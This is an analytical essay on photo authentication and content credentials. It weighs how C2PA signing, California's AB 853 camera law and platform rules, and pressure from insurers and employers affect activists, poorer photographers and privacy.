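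The danger depends on how many others use the same software. If 30 people in a district sign with it and 20 of them work for the group, the agency can guess that any one of them works for the group and have a two in three chance of being right, without other evidence. If 30,000 people there use the same model of phone with Google's one-use keys, the agency learns almost nothing from the record. An ordinary phone camera that signs by default may therefore protect an activist better than a specialist app built for activists, provided she keeps location off.

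### People who cannot sign

The people who most need to prove that a picture is real may have the most trouble doing so. WITNESS lists among them people with old phones, weak GPS or unreliable connections, and people who don't know English, because most of the apps it studied worked only in English. Starling Lab found that photographers who paired a professional camera with a phone to sign pictures had trouble with WiFi faults, flat batteries and managing several devices under pressure.

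Some people have also modified their phones to remove the maker's restrictions. Such a phone might be running a program that fakes its GPS position, so some capture apps switch off verification on it, much as Google withholds certificates from altered Pixels. These checks are reasonable defences against forgers, but they also deny verification to an activist who changed the software because she didn't trust the original.

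As signing spreads, genuine unsigned pictures will increasingly come from these groups. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 real photographs come from people who can sign easily, and 95% of those are signed. The other 100 come from people with old phones or reason to fear a record, and only 20% of those are signed. Then

900 × 0.05 = 45 and 100 × 0.80 = 80

so 80 of the 125 unsigned real pictures, or 64%, come from a tenth of the photographs. A newsroom that stopped accepting unsigned pictures would lose few from ordinary users and most of those from the people it most needs to hear from.

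WITNESS warned in 2019 that news organisations might do this to protect themselves from fakes. Courts could start doing the same without any new rule. *Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026), a technical paper on private authentication, acknowledges that in legal settings only pictures from participating manufacturers' hardware would come with positive verification. A lawyer for the policeman who broke the marcher's arm would point out to a jury that a picture lacked it.

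### How the warnings entered C2PA

After co-writing the 2019 study, Gregory worked on C2PA's harms modelling, which assesses how the standard could hurt people. He has also since praised Apple for not tying proof to identity. C2PA credits the 2019 study as a basis for its ratings. The *Initial Adoption Assessment* (2021) accompanied the first version of the standard. The table attached to version 2.4, from April 2026, is still dated June 2024, so it predates both the Pixel 10 and Apple's Reference Image.

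In that table, C2PA (2024) rates each harm for severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and disproportionate impact on vulnerable groups. Seven harms have the highest rating in all five columns. Two of these are overconfidence in technical signals and the lack of any way to contest a wrong result. The other five affect people who can't or won't sign, or whose accounts are trusted less than those of professionals. One of the five is an "implied falsehood" around media without credentials, and another is a two-tier system in which audiences trust large publishers and doubt small ones. The table rates the loss of anonymity slightly lower.

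C2PA offers only limited remedies for the harms it warns about. For older devices, it promises guidance on a minimal version that it had yet to develop. For implied falsehood, it mostly lists protections against forged or misleading manifests, which don't help someone whose picture has no manifest. Version 2.0 of the standard also made one of the problems worse by requiring signing software to have a certificate from an authority on C2PA's list. Earlier versions let software sign on behalf of a person or organisation without being on any trust list. C2PA concedes that the new requirement may shut out small media groups that want to sign their own work.

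### Opt-in signing, anonymity and public teaching

C2PA's first reply to these worries is that signing is voluntary. It recommends that products ask creators to opt in, although the Pixel 10 signs by default. The forensic analyst Hany Farid compared the choice to switching a camera's flash on or off. WITNESS objected that everyone can see what a flash does and that forgetting it only leaves the picture dark, whereas a photographer who misjudges the signing setting may lose her evidence or reveal her location. Photographers are also less free to decline once editors expect a signature. ProofMode exists because people in a crisis forget to open a special app, so a strict opt-in rule would leave many of them without proof.

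The second reply is that a C2PA record doesn't have to identify anyone, but whether it does depends on how designers set up their products. In another of the WITNESS scenarios, a filmmaker installs editing software that asks for her name. By default it attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the option to stop this is in an advanced menu she has never opened. When she sends a press freedom group an anonymous clip of managers confronting workers, her name goes with it. C2PA permits this default. A rule that software must ask before adding a name to each export would delay honest users by a few seconds and would have protected her.

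Anonymity also works best when nearly everyone signs, because then a signature doesn't single anyone out. But widespread signing makes unsigned pictures look more suspicious, so default signing helps activists with new phones while hurting those whose phones are too old to sign pictures.

The third reply is to teach the public that a missing signature means nothing. C2PA tells viewers that pictures without credentials may still deserve trust and that some people have good reasons not to sign. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise calls a manifest evidence when present and "silent when absent". But C2PA thinks its advice will matter most once many cameras sign, and by then a missing signature does count against a typical picture. Viewers would do better to ask whether this photographer could have signed safely. An editor can find out with a phone call, but someone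 who sees the picture on social media probably won't try.

How viewers read a missing credential is less certain than C2PA's ratings suggest, because the ratings are the judgment of its own task force and the experts it consulted, not measurements of viewers. The nearest evidence concerns other labels. YouTube found that people often took the tick beside a channel's name as an endorsement of its videos, though it only confirmed who ran the channel. Research cited by Google found that people take a missing AI label as a sign that an image is real. They will probably draw conclusions from a missing camera signature too, but those would count against the photographer. To test this directly, researchers could show people the same genuine protest picture with and without credentials, and tell some of them that the photographer had an old phone.

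## California's camera law and the risk of compulsory signing

From 2028, California will require new cameras and phones to attach a record of origin to their pictures by default, under AB 853, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. C2PA's first response to people who fear signing is that it is voluntary, and the law will make that less true for camera makers. The law doesn't penalise anyone for publishing a picture without a record, but once records are common, insurers, courts and employers may start to insist on them.

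### What camera makers have to do

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) covers any device that can record photographs, video or audio, including voice recorders, if its maker first produces it for sale in the state on or after 1 January 2028. The maker must let users include a hidden record, or "latent disclosure", and must embed it by default. The record gives the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version number, and the time and date when the content was captured or altered.

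The photographer's name and location are not on the statute's list. The Office of Senator Josh Becker wrote in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* that cameras would provide information about "when, where, and how" content originated, but "where" goes beyond the statute.

The law doesn't expressly require a signature either. Makers have to comply only as far as is technically feasible and consistent with "widely adopted specifications" from a standards body, and EXIF is arguably such a specification. Cameras have long written their make, model and the time into EXIF data. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, acknowledges that devices have embedded certain latent disclosures for years. A maker could therefore claim that ordinary metadata is enough. But anyone can rewrite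 EXIF data, so it would prove almost nothing, and people could deny a photograph as easily as before.

Supporters of the bill evidently wanted more. Consumer Reports, in a letter the committee quotes, expected the bill to speed up the adoption of standards such as C2PA's. Most large makers will probably choose C2PA, because platforms will have to recognise it. Apple would need to add to its present system, because Reference mode is off by default and works with only one of the phone's cameras. Sony could hardly keep selling a signature licence for new cameras that must sign by default.

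The Consumer Technology Association, which opposed the bill, argued that it imposed duties before the tools to meet them were widely available. Nikon's experience lends some support to that objection, though makers had more than two years' notice.

Makers that break the law face a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. If a court counted only days, a year of disobedience would cost

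365 × $5,000 = $1,825,000

which a large phone company would barely notice. If it also counted every camera, a maker that sold 100,000 of them could owe $500 million for a single day. The statute doesn't settle which is right. Only the state's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue, so a photographer whose camera ignored her wishes couldn't use this law against its maker.

### What the photographer can refuse

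A court would probably find that owners must be able to switch the record off, because an option has to be something they can decline. The law doesn't say this explicitly, though an earlier version did. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), amendments in September 2025 removed several duties from camera makers and platforms.

| | Bill in May 2025 | Law as signed |
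|---|---|---|
| Owner can opt out in the camera app | Required | Implied at most |
| Notice when the owner first uses the camera | Required | Not required |
| Sign on the screen while the record is on | Required | Not required |
| Secure signing hardware open to other companies' apps | Required | Not required |
| Platforms keeping personal provenance data | Banned | Not banned |
| Tools made mainly to remove the records | Banned | Not banned |

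A maker can therefore put the switch deep in a menu and never mention it. The woman at the protest might learn only after publishing the picture that her new phone was keeping a record. A notice and a small symbol on the screen would have cost makers very little.

The last change in the table helps her, however, because a ban on removal tools could have covered the apps that activists use to clean pictures before posting them. She can still use one of these apps if she knows that her picture contains something to remove.

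### What platforms must keep

From 1 January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data in the pictures they distribute and tell users what they find. The rule covers social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. A service counts as mass messaging if people can send something to more than 100 others at once, so some private chat apps may qualify.

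GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the platform rules as amended on 30 September 2026. A platform must show whether the data identify a picture as coming from a camera or an AI system, name the device or system, and let users inspect the details. As far as technically feasible, it must not knowingly strip signatures or "system provenance data", meaning data that nobody could reasonably connect to a particular user. These rules don't cover formats that neither comply nor interoperate with a standards body's widely adopted specifications, so Reference Images, in their present form, probably fall outside the law.

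The law's protection of personal data has a gap for digital signatures. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), the part of the Business and Professions Code that AB 853 amended, defined personal provenance data as provenance data containing personal information or unique device details that could reasonably be linked to a user. It barred AI companies' detection tools from displaying or keeping such data. AB 853 then excluded anything inside a digital signature from the definition. Its camera rules also don't mention personal provenance data, so they don't stop a maker from embedding a serial number.

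Platforms may delete a name or a GPS position from ordinary metadata, because the ban on stripping doesn't protect personal details in it. But a platform may not knowingly remove a signature, even one made with a lasting key that links the woman's protest picture to her birthday pictures. Under AB 2713, platforms needn't keep or display personal information, but this exemption applies only to their duties to detect and show provenance, not to the ban on stripping. One-use keys like Google's avoid the problem. Legislators could also let a platform substitute its own signature for any that identifies a person.

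A second law signed the same day, SB 1000, protects people's privacy better when they check for AI content. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that an AI company's checking tool generally can't reveal personal information found in a picture unless the person concerned has expressly consented. AB 2713 excuses platforms from displaying such information but doesn't forbid them to display it.

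### Courts, Washington and the European alternative

The 2026 amendments that Morrison Foerster describes mostly concern AI companies, and AB 2713 changes only the platform section. The start date for cameras could still change before 2028. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that AI executives met President Trump in late September to endorse a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight. Courts have blocked two other California laws, on election deepfakes, but those laws restricted what people could publish or platforms could carry, so the same objections would apply less well to the camera rule. If a court struck down the platform rules, the camera rule could survive, because AB 853's provisions are severable.

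The European Union regulates AI output but not cameras. Article 50 of its AI Act requires AI companies to mark synthetic content so that software can detect it, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Maxwell (2026) reports in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* that the European rules and California's rules for AI companies both took effect at the start of August 2026.

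California's plan goes further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) summarises it as labelling all AI content "fake", labelling much real content "real", and displaying both labels prominently. That leaves real photographs without a label in an awkward position. Suppose that 80% of fakes carry an AI mark and no real photographs carry any label. The absence of a label then multiplies the odds that a picture is real by

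1 / 0.2 = 5

If 95% of real photographs also carry a camera record, the factor becomes

0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25

An AI labelling law alone therefore makes the woman's unlabelled picture more believable, but adding a camera law makes it less believable. The European approach has its own weakness, because a careful forger will choose a generator that leaves no mark, so the absence of an AI label is no evidence that a picture isn't his work.

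People can also misuse the "fake" label. The committee describes feeding a real picture into an AI system that adds a watermark and changes nothing else. The policeman who broke the marcher's arm could do this with the protest photograph and spread the marked copy. Platforms would then tell viewers that it came from AI. The woman could respond with her signed original, if she had one. The teacher could do the same as the policeman with her leaked picture, but it would fail if her former partner produced the original with its camera record.

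### How an option becomes a condition

Private organisations can make signing compulsory without legislation, and Mounir Ibrahim, a former American diplomat in Syria, wants them to do so. In *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, Ibrahim (2026) argues that software now influences decisions from insurance claims to drone strikes, and that every consequential decision should rest on authenticated pictures. He is head of public affairs at Truepic, which sells authentication tools and supported AB 853, so his employer would profit from the rule he proposes.

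His argument still deserves an answer. He cites a study by Verisk, an insurance data company, in which 99% of insurers had encountered altered documents but only 32% felt very confident that they could detect deepfakes. He doubts that better AI will solve this problem, partly because simple changes to a picture's date or place are hard to detect. A signature with a trusted timestamp would expose some of those changes, but it wouldn't show that a homeowner had deliberately flooded her own kitchen.

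Whether an insurer can practically refuse unsigned pictures depends on how many honest customers sign theirs. Suppose it receives 10,000 claims with photographs, 500 of them fraudulent, and a tenth of the fraudsters manage to get their pictures signed.

| Honest customers who sign | Honest claims without a signature | Fraudulent claims without a signature | Honest claims refused for each fraud stopped |
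|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7,600 | 450 | 17 |
| 90% | 950 | 450 | 2 |
| 99% | 95 | 450 | 0.2 |

If only 20% of customers sent signed photographs, an insurer that refused unsigned claims would lose most of its customers. At 90%, it might pay unsigned claims only after an inspection. The delay would give the remaining customers a reason to switch signing on, and as the share approached 99%, the insurer would lose fewer customers by refusing unsigned claims outright. AB 853 could start this process by making the record a default. Fraudsters would adapt by photographing screens, so the insurer would gain less than the table suggests, but it would still refuse the claim of an honest customer with an old phone.

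Employers have more power to insist. A cleaning company could require a signed photograph of every finished room, taken with an app of its choice, and few cleaners could refuse. The pictures would show when each cleaner was working and perhaps where. California's SB 947, also signed on 30 September 2026, stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people, according to WilmerHale. The company therefore couldn't let software alone dismiss a cleaner over an unsigned picture, but a manager could still make signing a condition of the job.

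Juries may come to expect a record too, and platforms could show unsigned pictures to fewer people. AB 853 doesn't require platforms to do this, but it gives them the data they would need and doesn't protect users who switch the record off. Legislators could add that protection by requiring insurers and employers to accept another form of proof, such as an inspection or a witness. Ibrahim's rule would be much less harmful if an unsigned picture led to a human review instead of a refusal.

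### The ACLU's case and the replies to it

The American Civil Liberties Union opposes making authentication a general expectation. Gillmor and Stanley (2024) warn in *Attempts at a Technological Solution to Disinformation Will Do More Harm* that such an expectation could create a "technically-enforced oligopoly on journalistic media". They imagine an editor who receives a picture signed by a program that a creative child wrote at home. The editor can't know whether the child signs only authentic pictures and keeps the key secret, so the editor ends up trusting only companies like Adobe, Microsoft and Apple.

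This difficulty is greater for free software because anyone may change the program. A signature from it can't show that an unaltered version edited the picture unless somebody controls which versions get a key. Supporters reply that the standard is open. Ibrahim stresses that it lets different companies' devices and programs work together, and Adobe gives away a library for writing manifests. This openness addresses the fear that one company will own the format, but a free library doesn't come with a certificate that other people's software trusts. Opening secure signing hardware to independent apps, as the May 2025 bill required, would have met more of the ACLU's objection than an open format does.

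Gillmor and Stanley also warn that videos of official abuse might be dismissed as untrusted when they come from people in developing countries or poor American neighbourhoods who can't afford the latest devices. Ibrahim answers that the technology already exists on consumer devices, although he concedes that it will take time to become ubiquitous. AB 853 strengthens his answer, because it applies to cheap phones as well as expensive ones. However, a maker may claim that signing isn't technically feasible on its cheapest model, and the law doesn't cover a phone bought second-hand in 2027. Poorer photographers will probably get signing last, after editors and insurers have come to expect it.

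The ACLU's privacy argument starts with someone who has filmed police brutality and wants to see whether the officers will lie about it before she reveals the video. If she can make trusted edits only on a company's servers, and the company regularly complies with police requests, the officers may see the video first. C2PA's supporters can reply that the standard requires neither a server nor a name. The example is therefore a good reason to avoid some editing services, but not to reject signing altogether. However, the supporters' reply doesn't rule out the risk that a record will identify the photographer later.

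Gillmor and Stanley doubt that the proof would be reliable anyway. Besides stolen keys and photographed screens, they mention fake GPS signals, which could make secure hardware sign the wrong location without anyone touching the camera. Ibrahim replies that authentication is "not a silver bullet" but gives decision-makers a firmer basis. His reply is fair if they treat a signature as one piece of evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with his proposal to make authentication a condition of the decision.

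The ACLU recommends education and ordinary judgment about who posted a picture, why, and whether anyone disputes it. Newspapers and courts kept using photographs after Photoshop arrived because people relied on such context. Supporters of AB 853 answered that people increasingly can't tell real content from synthetic content without tools. Becker's office says the aim is to give people better information so they can decide for themselves whom to trust. For an editor who can call people to check a picture, context will often be more useful than a signature. Ibrahim's argument is stronger for software that processes thousands of claims from strangers, though that may also be a reason not to let software decide.

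### Recording an alibi

A person whom a deepfake falsely shows at a crime has no photograph of his own to sign. Chesney and Citron predicted in 2019 that companies would sell continuous, tamper-proof records of their customers' movements and surroundings, which a falsely accused customer could use to prove that he had been somewhere else. They expected politicians and celebrities, whose careers depend on their reputations, to be early customers.

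They also warned that the service could destroy the privacy of people who never bought it. Customers would record everyone around them, and the company would hold an extraordinary archive of their lives. Anyone without a log would start to look as if he had something to hide. Suppose that 5% of innocent people could produce a log that cleared them, and no guilty person could. Failing to produce one would barely change the odds of innocence, multiplying them by 0.95. If 80% of innocent people could, it would multiply the odds by 0.2, and the man in the green jacket would have a strong reason to start recording himself.

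A supporter of signing could reply that signed cameras make such logs less necessary. If nearly all real photographs carry a signature, the man can ask why the picture used against him has none. That defence works against an ordinary forger, but not against a police force that can get its forgeries signed. In that case he would need an alibi again. He could use a zero-knowledge proof of location to show that his phone had been within a kilometre of his home at the time, without revealing the rest of his day. The police could still say that he had left his phone at home.
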